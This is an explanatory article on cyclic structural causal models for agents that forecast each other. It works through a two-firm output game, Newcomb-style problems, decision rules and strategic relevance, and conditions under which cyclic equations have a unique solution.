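# Cyclic causal models and feedback equilibria for agents that predict each other

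## Structural causal models and the loop that mutual prediction creates

A cyclic causal model is a mathematical description of cause and effect in which at least one variable influences itself through other variables. For example, the price of a good affects how much of it people buy, and how much they buy affects the price. Agents that predict each other create the same kind of loop. If two rival firms each plan their output using an accurate forecast of the other's, each firm's output depends on the other's. Most textbook methods of causal reasoning assume no such loops exist, so anyone modeling these agents needs to know what the loop represents and which methods still work.

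### Equations, graphs and interventions

Causal modellers mostly work with structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the rule by which other variables and outside noise set that variable. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, write the rule for variable i as x_i = f_i(x, e), where x is the list of all the variables that the model explains and e is the list of exogenous variables, which are outside inputs, such as the weather, that the model's equations do not determine. The modeller supplies only a probability distribution for the exogenous variables. In each equation, the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, so rearranging the terms would be valid algebra but would change the causal claim.

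Take two firms, A and B, that make the same good. A has a standing contract for about 8 units and announces its output a. B hears the announcement and then chooses its own output b:

a = 8 + noise

b = 12 − ½a + noise

The graph of an SCM has a node for each variable and an arrow into each variable from every variable that its equation actually depends on. Leaving out the noise, the graph here has one arrow, a → b. A cycle is a chain of arrows that returns to the variable where it began. A graph without cycles is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, and its variables can be ordered so that each comes after its causes. One can therefore compute the variables in that order, in this case by drawing the noise, computing a, and then putting a into the equation for b. An acyclic SCM therefore always has exactly one solution, which Bongers and colleagues call trivial. Whether a model has exactly one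 solution is no longer trivial once there are cycles.

Intervening on a variable X, written do(X = x), means replacing the equation for X with the fixed value x and solving the remaining equations again. Under do(a = 10), B's output becomes 12 − 5 = 7. Under do(b = 10), the equation for a is unchanged, so A still makes 8. But if the two noise terms are independent and normal with mean zero and equal variance, an observer who merely sees B make 10 should expect A to have made 7.2, because a high b is evidence of a low a.

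A structural equation, unlike a summary of data, describes the result of an experiment that someone could at least conceive. Haavelmo (2015) used the demand curve as an example in *Structural Models and Econometrics*, a talk he gave in 1954 and never published. The curve describes how much a consumer would buy if an experimenter set the price at one level after another while holding the consumer's income and other prices constant. Likewise, under the equation for b, if an experimenter set A's output at one level after another, B's output should fall by half a unit for every unit added to A's.

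### Two firms that forecast each other

Now remove the contract and the announcement. The firms choose separately, neither sees the other's choice, and each has only a forecast to go on:

a = 12 − ½ × (A's forecast of b) + noise

b = 12 − ½ × (B's forecast of a) + noise

The numbers come from each firm maximizing its profit. Suppose each unit earns a profit of 24 minus the two firms' total output. A's profit is then a × (24 − a − b), which is largest at a = 12 − ½b. That output is A's best response, meaning the action that serves an agent best given what it predicts the others will do. A's best response is 7 if it expects B to make 10, and 10 if it expects B to make 4. The noise covers anything that makes actual output differ from the plan, such as a breakdown, and can stay at zero for now.

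These equations are not yet circular, and they yield two outputs even if the forecasts are wild guesses. If A guesses that B will make 4, and B guesses that A will make 6, then A makes 10, B makes 9, and both guesses are wrong. The equations become circular when the forecasts must be accurate, because the actual outputs then replace the forecasts, giving a = 12 − ½b and b = 12 − ½a. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 12 − ½(12 − ½a) = 6 + ¼a, so a = 8 and b = 8.

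The pair (8, 8) is a fixed point, an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations at once. It is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. At (8, 8) each firm earns 8 × (24 − 16) = 64, and if A alone moved to 7 or 9 it would earn 63. But calling the fixed point an equilibrium of the market requires an explanation of why two firms would end up there, which is not in the equations.

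Once the model includes noise again, an accurate forecast can mean one that is correct on average or one that is correct in each case. If a new machine adds 3 units to A's output and neither firm could have foreseen it, each still forecasts that the other will make 8, so A makes 11 and B makes 8. B's forecast was correct on average but wrong in this case. If both firms foresee the machine and all its consequences, their outputs must solve a = 15 − ½b and b = 12 − ½a, which gives a = 12 and b = 6. B cuts back because it expects A to make more, and A expands further because it expects B to cut back, so A's output rises by 4 units instead of 3.

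### A loop without a loop in time

A modeller can't compute these outputs one at a time, as in the DAG, because computing a requires the value of b and computing b requires the value of a. The modeller must instead solve the equations together, and check whether a solution exists and whether it is unique.

The graph can contain a loop even though no cause runs backwards in time and no event repeats. Suppose the firms forecast on Monday and produce on Tuesday. Each firm's forecast causes its own output, and nothing on Tuesday affects Monday. A graph of these four quantities has just two arrows, one from each firm's forecast to its output, so it is acyclic and consists of two unconnected pieces.

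The missing links appear when the modeller requires the forecasts to be accurate, which adds two equations:

A's forecast of b = b

B's forecast of a = a

Reading each of these as a rule that sets the forecast adds two more arrows, which complete the cycle a → B's forecast → b → A's forecast → a. Without the forecasts, the cycle reduces to a → b and b → a.

These accuracy equations differ in kind from the firms' own equations. Haavelmo's test works well on A's best response, because an experimenter can hand A a forecast and count what A makes. No comparable experiment supports the claim that Tuesday's output sets Monday's forecast. The equation states a condition on the forecast and the output together, and something else, such as A's skill in reasoning about B, has to explain why the condition holds. Herman Wold, a Swedish statistician and Haavelmo's main opponent on these questions, objected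 to such mixtures throughout economics. In a reply that the editors of Haavelmo's talk reproduce, he found the rationale of "mixing causal relations with identities or equilibrium relations" as obscure as ever. His objection is strong in the case of mutual prediction, because anyone who draws an arrow from b to A's forecast also needs to explain what keeps the forecast true.

### Where such loops come from

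There are at least three such accounts, and the same pair of equations fits all of them.

The most familiar is repeated adjustment that a modeller summarises as a steady state. If two firms both begin with an output of 12 and each responds to its rival's output from the week before, their outputs in the following weeks are 6, 9, 7.5, 8.25 and so on, approaching 8. A graph with a separate node for each firm in each week has no cycle, since every arrow points forward in time; *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes this way of showing feedback in a DAG. The cycle appears when the modeller drops the dates and writes down only where the process settles. Bongers and colleagues trace causal cycles to this step, or to the related one of approximating a process over time, and give price and quantity in a market as an example.

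Biology has many loops of this sort. In *Modelling mechanisms with causal cycles*, Clarke, Leuridan and Williamson (2013) counted 154 images of causal processes in a medical textbook and classed 51 as at least partly cyclic. One of their examples is the thyroid. A hormone from the hypothalamus stimulates the pituitary gland, a pituitary hormone stimulates the thyroid to release thyroxine, and thyroxine inhibits the hypothalamus. Over long periods the hormone levels tend towards equilibrium, but over short periods a single level may move away from it. Whether a steady-state model is useful therefore depends on the time scale the modeller is interested in.

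In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) proposed a general interpretation in which a system of mutually dependent equations gets its causal meaning from an underlying causal chain, which the system either approximates or describes in equilibrium. In *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, Strotz (1960) argued that using this approximation gives the model the wrong form. He also examined how much the error matters for estimation when a modeller treats last period's values as current because the lag is short.

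A published forecast creates a loop without repetition when its subject responds to it. Suppose a trade journal forecasts each firm's output, and both firms believe the forecast. If the journal prints 10 for each firm, each makes 7, and the forecast fails because the firms have read it. If it prints 6, each makes 9. Only a forecast of 8 comes true. Here a signal does pass from the forecast to the outcome. The other half of the loop is the editor's choice of number, because an editor who wants to be right has to work out how the firms will respond before printing it.

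Two reasoners can model each other without communicating. Suppose the two managers are in separate rooms, each with a full description of the market and of how the other thinks, and neither sends or reads anything. A's manager sees that B's output depends on B's forecast of her own, traces this circular dependence, and may conclude that 8 and 8 are the only outputs at which both forecasts are correct. If her forecast is right, it is because she and her rival have reasoned correctly from the same facts. The arrows between a and b are hardest to justify in this case, because neither output has caused the other in the ordinary sense.

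With zero noise, all of these stories end at (8, 8), so an observer who finds both firms making 8 cannot tell which story is true. The stories give different results if B is forced to make 10 from now on. A firm that adjusts weekly moves to 7 as soon as it sees the new figure. A firm that relies on the journal moves only if the journal prints that figure. The manager in the closed room goes on making 8 unless her model of B already took the change into account. A modeller who writes a ⇄ b without saying which situation it describes has not specified how A responds to the change.

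### From path diagrams to a general theory

Early causal diagrams had no loops. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path diagrams in 1918, and Wright (1934), in *The Method of Path Coefficients*, still described their variables as standing in a "typically branching sequential order". His 1925 study of the American corn and hog markets used six equations without a cycle. Goldberger (1972), in *Structural Equation Methods in the Social Sciences*, quotes a footnote in which Wright wished to let the quantity of hogs affect their price, but held that "such reciprocal relations" required an extension of the method. Stock and Trebbi (2003), in *Who Invented IV Regression?*, find that extension in an appendix to a 1928 book on tariffs by Wright's father Philip, which treats supply and demand as two simultaneous equations. In 1943 Haavelmo considered the general pair y = ax + ε₁ and x = by + ε₂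 and showed that the coefficient a is not the slope from a regression of y on x. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, reads a as the change in y per unit of x when someone, such as a government, controls x directly. Wold preferred recursive (acyclic) systems, and he and Haavelmo debated the question at a meeting in Uppsala in 1954, where Richard Stone sided with Haavelmo and Henri Theil with Wold. A 1960 paper by Wold and Strotz attempted a synthesis. Haavelmo had simulated a policy by adding an adjustable term to one equation; the paper simplified this to deleting the equation, and Pearl traces the do-operator to that step. The dispute continued with Basmann (1963), who in *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations* offered a counter-example to the claim that only triangular systems, whose equations can be solved one after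 another, are causal. Half a century later, Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, still held that DAGs cannot in general handle simultaneous causality.

In 2021, Stephan Bongers, Patrick Forré, Jonas Peters and Joris Mooij published a general theory of SCMs that allows cycles, nonlinear equations and unobserved variables together. Much of it describes the problems that cycles can cause. An SCM with cycles may have no solution, or several that imply different probability distributions. It may have one solution before an intervention and none after. The usual rules for reading independence off the graph may also fail. Bongers and colleagues prove conditions that rule out each of these problems, and they single out a class of models, the simple SCMs, that may contain cycles but keep most of the convenience of a DAG.

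## Deciding whether the loop belongs in the graph

A cyclic graph is harder to work with than an acyclic one, so it makes sense to look for an acyclic graph that does the same job before drawing a ⇄ b. Modellers commonly do this by indexing the variables by time, adding a hidden common cause, letting predictions depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its act, or giving the agent a model of its situation as an input. Each method works for some agents, but none is enough for two agents who each respond accurately to how the other would choose.

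### Dating the variables

If firms A and B really adjust week by week, the modeller can remove the cycle by giving every variable a date:

a this week = 12 − ½ × (b last week)

b this week = 12 − ½ × (a last week)

The dated graph also answers a question that a ⇄ b cannot, namely how long A takes to react when B changes course.

In exchange, the modeller has to know how the firms adjust. Suppose each firm moves only halfway each week from its current output towards its best response. Starting from 12, both firms make 9, 8.25 and 8.06 in the next three weeks and eventually settle at 8, as they would if they adjusted fully each week. But if someone then forces B to keep making 10, A goes to 7.5 and then to 7.25, instead of straight to 7. Someone who has seen only the settled outputs cannot tell which equations to write.

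The dates must also be close enough together. If the firms adjust weekly, the gap between a firm's output and 8 halves each week, so a gap of 4 units shrinks to less than a thousandth of a unit over the thirteen weeks of a quarter. If the figures come out only quarterly, each firm then seems to respond to its rival's output in the same quarter, which brings the loop back into the graph.

When the firms choose only once, there is no previous week to refer to. Numbering the steps of a manager's reasoning instead ("if B makes 12 I should make 6, but then B should make 9") does give a chain, but the third step is A's manager's thought about b, not b itself. Secretly forcing B to make 10 would not change that thought. The graph would contain one chain for each manager and no arrow between the chains. If the two chains end at matching numbers, it is because both managers started from the same facts,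 which are a common cause.

### A hidden common cause

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a prediction that needs a common cause. An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and may take both or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box ("one-box"), and nothing if the predictor forecast that the agent would take both ("two-box"). The predictor filled the boxes beforehand and has been right in 99% of past cases.

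The act and the prediction are correlated, but neither causes the other. The act comes too late to change the prediction, and the agent never sees the prediction, so changing it would not change the act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, therefore add a node for the agent's predisposition, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. The payoff depends on the act and the prediction, and the graph has no cycle.

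People who accept this graph can still disagree about what to do. An evidential decision theorist treats the act as evidence about what the opaque box holds. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and two-boxing is worth $11,000. A causal decision theorist computes the effect of do(act), which cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the act. The contents of the opaque box then don't depend on the choice, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the box holds.

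Wolpert and Benford (2013), in *The Lesson of Newcomb's Paradox*, argue that the two answers assume different probabilistic structures and so do not share a graph. In one, the agent sets the probabilities of the choice, and the predictor's accuracy fixes how the prediction depends on that choice. In the other, the prediction has its own distribution, which the agent's choice cannot change. They argue that these structures are incompatible, so the dispute is about which problem the agent faces. The predisposition graph weakens this claim somewhat, because it supports both calculations. But do(one-box) removes the act's dependence on the predisposition, which is what made the predictor right 99% of the time, so the causal calculation concerns a situation in which that accuracy need not hold. MacDermott and colleagues concede this when they describe estimating the causal quantities by experiment,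 since the experimenter would have to assign acts at random in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses structural equations with independent noise terms, so any shared influence on two variables must appear as its own variable. In the running example, a gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. If other factors affect both smoking and cancer, Sjölander adds another node for them. By that rule, anyone who draws Newcomb's problem with no arrow between act and prediction has to include a node for whatever makes the two agree.

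In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two programs with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The shared code is the common cause of their decision rules. A decision rule is how an agent turns what it observes into an action. So the graph has an arrow from the code to each rule and none between the rules.

Whether that graph is right depends on what it means to change one program's rule. If the change alters only one copy's compiled result, the causation is physical and the twin's rule stays the same. If it alters what the code computes wherever it runs, the twin's rule changes too, and the graph needs an arrow from one rule to the other. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical-causal model. It explains why an agent might cooperate to make its twin cooperate, but they admit that it lacks a foundation. Nobody has a formal theory of logical causation, so nobody can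 yet say, even in principle, how to determine the effects of such a change by observation and experiment.

The logical arrow could just as well point the other way. MacDermott and colleagues mention mutual causation between the two rules as an alternative in a footnote, but set it aside because they model the world from the viewpoint of one agent. A modeller outside both agents has no such reason to favour one direction. If the agents are exact copies, this hardly matters, because the modeller can use a single node for what their program computes, with an arrow to each choice. But two firms with different managers have no single program to put in that node.

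They may still share causes, but those causes can explain very little, as the example shows. Suppose each unit earns K minus the two firms' total output, where K is the strength of demand and both managers know it. Each firm then makes K/3 units, or 8 when K = 24. A graph with only the arrows K → a and K → b reproduces exactly how the two outputs move together when demand changes. But if both managers foresee the new machine that adds 3 units to A's output, then at K = 24 this graph gives 11 for A and 8 for B instead of the correct 12 and 6, because nothing in it connects the machine to B.

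The modeller can repair the graph with an arrow from the machine to b. Each unit of added capacity then raises a by 4/3 and lowers b by 2/3. Econometricians call this solved system the reduced form, and it is acyclic and correct. But the modeller must solve the loop to get these figures. Every other foreseen change needs its own arrows and figures, which can't be worked out from the repaired graph. A common cause explains why two choices agree, but not how one agent would respond to a change in the other.

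### Predicting the rule instead of the act

A variant called Transparent Newcomb creates an actual contradiction. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. In one version, the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box. An agent who one-boxes if and only if the million is missing makes either forecast wrong. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it puts in the million, and the agent sees it and takes both boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing, it leaves out the million, and the agent takes only the empty box.

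Let p be 1 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and 0 otherwise, and let x be 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 otherwise. An accurate prediction requires p = x, but the agent does the opposite of the forecast, so x = 1 − p. No value of p satisfies both equations. The graph has an arrow from prediction to act, because the agent looks at the box, and one from act to prediction, because the prediction has to match the act.

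MacDermott and colleagues report that Meacham (2010) deals with this by stipulating that agents may not follow such rules. MacDermott and colleagues themselves prefer to change what the predictor predicts. In their version, the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box *upon seeing a full box*. The table compares the two versions for every deterministic rule, assuming the predictor never errs.

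| The agent's rule | Consistent outcomes if the predictor forecasts the act | Outcome if the predictor forecasts the response to a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Box full | Box full; agent gets $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Box empty | Box empty; agent gets $1,000 |
| One-box if and only if the box is full | Either full or empty | Box full; agent gets $1,000,000 |
| One-box if and only if the box is empty | None | Box empty; agent gets nothing |

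When the predictor forecasts the act, one rule allows more than one outcome and another allows none. Every rule leads to exactly one outcome if the predictor instead forecasts the response to a full box. The perverse agent in the last row would take both boxes if the million were there. The predictor forecasts this correctly and leaves the box empty, so the forecast is never tested.

MacDermott and colleagues generalise this into the principle that an accurate prediction should depend on an agent's decision rule and not on its decision. They represent this with a mechanised graph, a causal graph in which each variable has an extra node that sets how it responds to its causes. For the act, this extra node is the decision rule. The rule has an arrow to the act and a path to the prediction through the predictor's own mechanism. The prediction has an arrow to the act, since the agent sees the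 box. None of these arrows leads back to the rule, so there is no cycle. The decision rule also replaces the predisposition in the ordinary Newcomb graph, so the modeller no longer needs a separate node for it.

This change to the graph also changes the advice to the agent. An agent that sees the million and changes only its act gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, but changing its rule also changes what the predictor does. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent disposed to two-box can expect about $11,000, while one committed to one-boxing when the box is full can expect $990,010.

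All this assumes that the predictor has some access to the agent's rule, for instance by reading its code, and that the agent settled on the rule before the prediction. It also changes the question from what the agent will do to what rule it follows. A trade journal that prints a figure for A's output has forecast an act, and the forecast is wrong if A produces a different amount, however well the editor understands A's rule.

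### Giving the agent a model as an input

In the one-shot game, A's manager can rely only on her beliefs about B. A modeller can therefore draw an arrow to a from the manager's model of the market, which contains the demand and a forecast of b, but no arrow from b itself. The manager produces the quantity that maximises profit according to her model. The model describes later events, including the effects of her own act, but she has it before she acts, so the arrows run forward in time.

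An observer who only sees A make 8 units can't tell this manager from a machine stuck at 8, but a change in demand would distinguish them. Suppose demand weakens so that each unit earns 18 minus total output, and the manager knows this but still expects B to make 8. She then makes 5, while the stuck machine still makes 8.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of three squares goes left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If that probability fell to 0.1 and the mouse knew it, the mouse would start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

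Sjölander also makes the agent's model a variable, to separate what the agent believes from what is true. An agent who follows causal decision theory then picks the act that, according to that possibly mistaken model, has the highest expected payoff under an intervention. Gal and Pfeffer (2008) took the idea further in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, where each node is an agent's mental model and one agent's model may refer to another's. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) count these networks among several graphical models of games that lack rigorous causal reasoning.

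The weak point is where the model comes from. If it is an exogenous input, nothing makes it accurate, and the firms are back to guessing. Alternatively, each manager's model of her rival could contain a model of herself, and so on down to an imaginary firm that ignores its rival and makes 12. A manager who reasons one step beyond that firm makes 6, with two steps she makes 9, and with three she makes 7.5. The graph is acyclic at every depth. But if both managers stop after three steps, each makes 7.5 while expecting the other to make 9. More steps shrink this error, but no finite number removes it. Programs that simulate each other face the same difficulty. Both forecasts are exactly right only when each firm makes 8, and requiring them to be right puts the loop back in the graph.

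### Where the loop comes back

In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor's response depends on the agent's rule, but the graph takes that rule as given. In the market, the two firms predict each other, and each firm's best rule depends on the other's rule.

Hammond and colleagues give the general framework for this case. They start from an acyclic graph of a game, with nodes for chance events and for each agent's decisions and payoffs. They add a node for each decision rule and a node for the parameters of each remaining variable. An arrow goes into a decision rule from anything the agent would consider when choosing it, including other agents' rules. Their definition explicitly allows these arrows to form cycles.

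To decide which arrows between rules are needed, they build on strategic relevance, a concept from Koller and Milch (2003). B's rule is strategically relevant to A's if changing B's rule alone can make an optimal rule for A stop being optimal. (The full definition also excludes rules that would choose badly in situations that never arise.) Neither firm sees the other's choice, so a rule in the simultaneous game is just a quantity. If B's rule is "make 8", A's best rule is "make 8". If B's rule becomes "make 10", A's best rule becomes "make 7". So B's rule is relevant to A's, and by the same reasoning A's is relevant to B's.

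One can also find this out from the graph alone. To do so, one adds a node for B's rule with an arrow to b, then asks whether learning B's rule could change the forecast of A's profit made by someone who already knows A's output and everything A observed before choosing it. Here it could, because B's rule affects b, b affects A's profit, and A has not observed b. The same reasoning applies to A's rule and B's profit, so the relevance graph has an arrow in each direction between the two rules, which makes a cycle, even though there are no arrows between the firms' outputs. The same is true of two home insurers that quote prices simultaneously, one of the cases that Hammond and colleagues work through.

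The result changes if B sees A's output first. B's profit depends only on a and b, and B knows a when it chooses b, so A's rule is not strategically relevant to B's. B's rule is still relevant to A's. The only arrow between the rules now runs from B's to A's, against the order of play, so the modeller can solve for the rules one at a time. B's best rule is b = 12 − ½a. Given that rule, A's profit is a × (12 − ½a), which is largest at a = 12, and B then produces 6. Whether the cycle exists therefore depends on what each agent observes before it chooses.

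Whether the loop belongs in the graph also depends on how much rationality the modeller assumes. Strategic relevance assumes that B's rule is a good answer to every output A might announce. If B's rule only has to be best given what A actually does, then A's rule matters to B's, because it determines which of B's answers are used. Hammond and colleagues generalise relevance to cover both assumptions, and under the weaker one this sequential game has a cycle between the rules too.

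To test whether an arrow belongs in the graph, Kenton and colleagues propose changing one variable and checking whether a second responds, while holding all the others fixed. This recovers the right graph even when it has cycles. Suppose someone secretly forces B to make 10 on the day. A still makes 8, so there is no arrow from b to a. If instead B's rule changes to "make 10" and A's manager learns of it before she chooses, she makes 7, so there is an arrow from B's rule to hers. The effects of an intervention depend heavily on whether agents know of it in advance. For agents who play repeatedly and can learn only from experience, Kenton and colleagues suggest changing a rule in every round, so that the others have time to adapt, and changing an act in a single round, after everyone's behaviour has settled.

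So for two managers who choose once, the loop belongs between their decision rules. This is less awkward than an arrow from Tuesday's output to Monday's forecast, because A's manager can respond on Monday to the way B chooses, without anything travelling back from Tuesday. But much of causal modelling assumes that changing the mechanism behind one variable leaves the mechanisms behind the others alone, and that assumption fails when agents adapt to each other.

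Hammond and colleagues caution that their cycles represent only game-theoretic equilibria, so the framework isn't necessarily suited to arbitrary dynamical systems or sets of simultaneous equations. A loop among hormones, or among prices that affect each other from week to week, needs a different justification.

### The case for acyclic graphs, and the reply

A good argument for insisting on acyclic graphs is that a causal model should determine what would happen if someone changed something. An acyclic model always does, but a cyclic one may not. Kenton and colleagues report White and Chalak's (2009) claim that without a unique solution, the variables' responses are ill-defined and causal discourse breaks down. Strotz and Wold's older point that influence takes time also supports acyclic graphs. On this view, a cycle always means that the modeller has left something out, such as the timing,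 the reasoning or the way the agents arrive at one equilibrium, and adding it removes the cycle. White and Chalak's own framework follows this approach. According to Hammond and colleagues, it specifies the algorithms by which agents select their actions and the procedure that selects one equilibrium from many.

However, the modeller often doesn't know the missing piece. Suppose the two firms must each adopt one of two technical standards, and each profits only if they match. There is an equilibrium in which both adopt the old standard and another in which both adopt the new one. An acyclic model in which both managers favour the old standard gives a single answer, but only because the modeller assumed it. Hammond and colleagues would instead report an answer for each equilibrium. In their main example, a worker may go to university to impress an employer who cannot observe how hard-working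 the worker is. They report that the worker's expected payoff, given that the worker went, is 3.5 in some equilibria and 4 in others. This is less informative than a single answer, but a claim that holds in every equilibrium is still a causal claim, and it doesn't rest on an invented procedure.

The objection about missing or multiple solutions doesn't apply to the two firms' outputs, since (8, 8) is the only solution. The objection about omitted steps has some force, because an acyclic graph of the managers' reasoning presumably exists. But its nodes are thoughts that nobody measures, and a modeller who wanted the effect of the new machine would still have to solve the loop to get the right figures. The acyclic graph is better when the modeller knows the steps, but the cycle is better when the modeller knows only that each agent responds correctly to the other, because it doesn't require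 guessing at the steps.

### A short procedure

1. Check whether the forecasts have to be accurate. If each agent acts on a forecast that may well be wrong, the forecasts are ordinary causes of the acts, and the graph is acyclic already.
2. Find out whether the agents adjust in rounds, and whether the data are frequent enough to show the rounds. If so, date the variables.
3. Settle what the model is for. If it only has to reproduce how the choices vary together, and nobody will ask how one agent responds to a change in the other, a common cause is enough.
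4. Otherwise, change one agent's decision rule, let the other agent know, and see whether the other's rule changes. Then do the same in the opposite direction. A thought experiment will do if a real one is impossible. If only one agent responds, let that agent's prediction depend on the other's rule and keep the graph acyclic. If both respond, draw the cycle between the two rules, and check next that the equations have a solution.

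## Checking that the equations have exactly one solution

The graph a ⇄ b does not reveal whether its equations have a solution. The two firms' equations had exactly one, (8, 8). But suppose the firms stop maximizing profit, and each instead tops up the market to a total of 12 units:

a = 12 − b

b = 12 − a

Now any split of the 12 units satisfies both equations. If A wants the total to be 15 while B still wants 12, no pair of outputs satisfies both. All three versions have the same two arrows, so the modeller has to check the equations.

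### Solutions, subsets and simple models

Bongers and colleagues define a solution of an SCM as a pair of random variables, one for the noise and one for everything the model explains. The noise must have the distribution the modeller specified, and the equations must hold with probability one. Their smallest example of a model with too many solutions is x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁. The equations hold whenever the two variables are equal, so x₁ can have any probability distribution. Changing the first equation to x₁ = x₂ + 1 leaves no solution, because x₁ would have to be 1 greater than itself.

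An intervention fixes some variables and leaves the equations for the rest unchanged, so a modeller who plans to intervene needs those remaining equations to have solutions too. A model is *uniquely solvable* with respect to a subset of its variables if, for almost every value of the noise and every value of the variables outside the subset, the subset's equations have exactly one solution. "Almost every" means that noise values with a total probability of zero can be ignored. The condition must hold for every value of the variables outside the subset because an experimenter could set them to values that would never arise on their own. If a model is uniquely solvable with respect to all its variables, it implies exactly one probability distribution for them.

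A *simple* SCM is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. The original model of the two firms is simple because the first equation gives one a for any b, the second gives one b for any a, and the two together give one pair for each value of the noise. The top-up versions meet the first two conditions but not the third, so they are not simple.

A model with ten variables has 1,023 non-empty subsets, but the modeller can skip many of them. Bongers and colleagues prove in their *Supplement to "Foundations of Structural Causal Models"* that it is enough to check single variables and sets whose members can all reach each other along arrows without leaving the set.

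Another example in the supplement shows that a set of equations may not have exactly one solution even when two overlapping sets that make it up each do. The equation x₂ = x₂ leaves x₂ free, the equation for x₁ has a solution only if x₂ = 1, and the equation for x₃ has one only if x₂ = −1. The equations for x₁ and x₂ together have exactly one solution, and so do the equations for x₂ and x₃, but all three together have none. Checking single variables would have caught the problem here, since x₂ = x₂ already fails.

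### What can fail, and what simple models restore

Bongers and colleagues list six convenient properties of acyclic SCMs, none of which holds for cyclic SCMs in general. Simple SCMs have all six, though one only in a weaker form.

| Property of acyclic SCMs | What can happen with a cycle | In a simple SCM |
|---|---|---|
| The model implies one probability distribution | It implies none, or several | Restored |
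| This remains true after any intervention | An intervention removes the solution or adds others | Restored |
| The modeller can drop variables and keep a model of the rest (marginalisation) | No smaller model gives the same effects | Restored, and the smaller model is also simple |
| Dropping variables adds no arrows beyond those that the original graph implies | Unexpected arrows appear | Restored |
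| The graph implies independences between variables (the Markov property) | The usual rule for finding them gives wrong answers | A weaker rule always works; the usual one works in special cases |
| A variable affects only those it can reach along arrows | It affects others too | Restored |

Marginalisation fails for the model with equations x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, x₂ = x₂ and x₃ = 0. If an experimenter fixes x₂ and x₃ at values that don't add up to zero, the equation for x₁ has no solution. A model of x₂ and x₃ alone can't reproduce this result, because once both variables are fixed it has nothing left to solve and so always has a solution.

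The last row of the table is more surprising. In one of the paper's examples, x₁ is pure noise, the equation for x₃ is x₃ = x₃, x₄ = x₃, and the equation for x₂ has a solution only when x₁ = x₃. The graph has arrows from x₁ and x₃ to x₂ and from x₃ to x₄, but no directed path from x₁ to x₄. Any solution must have x₃ = x₁, so setting x₁ to 5 still makes x₄ equal 5. This effect arises because the equations would otherwise have no solution, which is not a causal mechanism in the usual sense.

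### Linear equations

A linear model has the form x = Bx + u, where the entry of B in row i and column j is the change in xᵢ per unit of xⱼ, and u is the sum of the constants and the noise. Rearranging gives (I − B)x = u, where I is the identity matrix. This equation has exactly one solution for every u if and only if det(I − B) is not zero.

For two agents whose responses to each other have slopes s and t, the determinant is 1 − st. It is ¾ for the profit-maximizing firms, whose slopes are −½, and 0 for the top-up firms, whose slopes are −1. When the determinant is zero, the equations have either infinitely many solutions or none, depending on u, as with the targets of 12 and 15.

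To check a subset, the modeller deletes the rows and columns of I − B that belong to the other variables and takes the determinant of what remains. These smaller determinants and the full one are the principal minors of I − B. A linear SCM is simple if and only if every principal minor is nonzero. The minors for the two firms are 1, 1 and ¾, so their model is simple.

The two-firm result extends to any number of identical firms. If k firms share the market, each one's best response is 12 minus half the others' total, and the determinant is (k + 1)/2ᵏ, which is never zero. For three firms the determinant is ½ and each firm makes 6 units. For four firms the determinant is 5/16. Any subset of the firms has a determinant of the same form, so the model is simple for every k.

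The standard market model passes the test as a whole but isn't simple. Demand falls with price, supply rises with price, and price adjusts until the two are equal. The *Supplement to "Foundations of Structural Causal Models"* writes the last condition as

price = price + demand − supply

The determinant for all three variables is positive. It equals the slope of supply minus the slope of demand, both with respect to price. But price appears on both sides of its own equation with a coefficient of 1, so the minor for price alone is 1 − 1 = 0. If a government fixes the quantity supplied, price and demand adjust and the model has one solution. If it fixes supply and demand at different levels, the model has no solution, and in the underlying process the price would rise or fall forever.

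These checks are needed because agents don't choose their responses at random. Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range almost never give a determinant of exactly zero, but if two sellers each promise to match the other's price, both have a slope of exactly 1 and the determinant is exactly zero.

### An intervention that destroys the solution

A third party can hide this problem. Take the equations

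x₁ = x₂ + x₃ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + e₂

x₃ = x₂ + e₃

Let x₁ and x₂ be the prices of two sellers and x₃ a regulator's surcharge, each measured as a deviation from its usual level. Seller 2 matches seller 1's price, while seller 1 matches seller 2's price and adds the surcharge. The regulator moves the surcharge one for one with seller 2's price.

Here det(I − B) = −1, so the model has exactly one solution. Substituting the second equation into the first cancels x₁ and leaves x₃ = −(e₁ + e₂). The third equation then gives x₂ = −(e₁ + e₂ + e₃), and the second gives x₁ = −(e₁ + 2e₂ + e₃). For example, if e₁ = e₂ = 1 and e₃ = 0, then x₁ = −3, x₂ = −2 and x₃ = −2.

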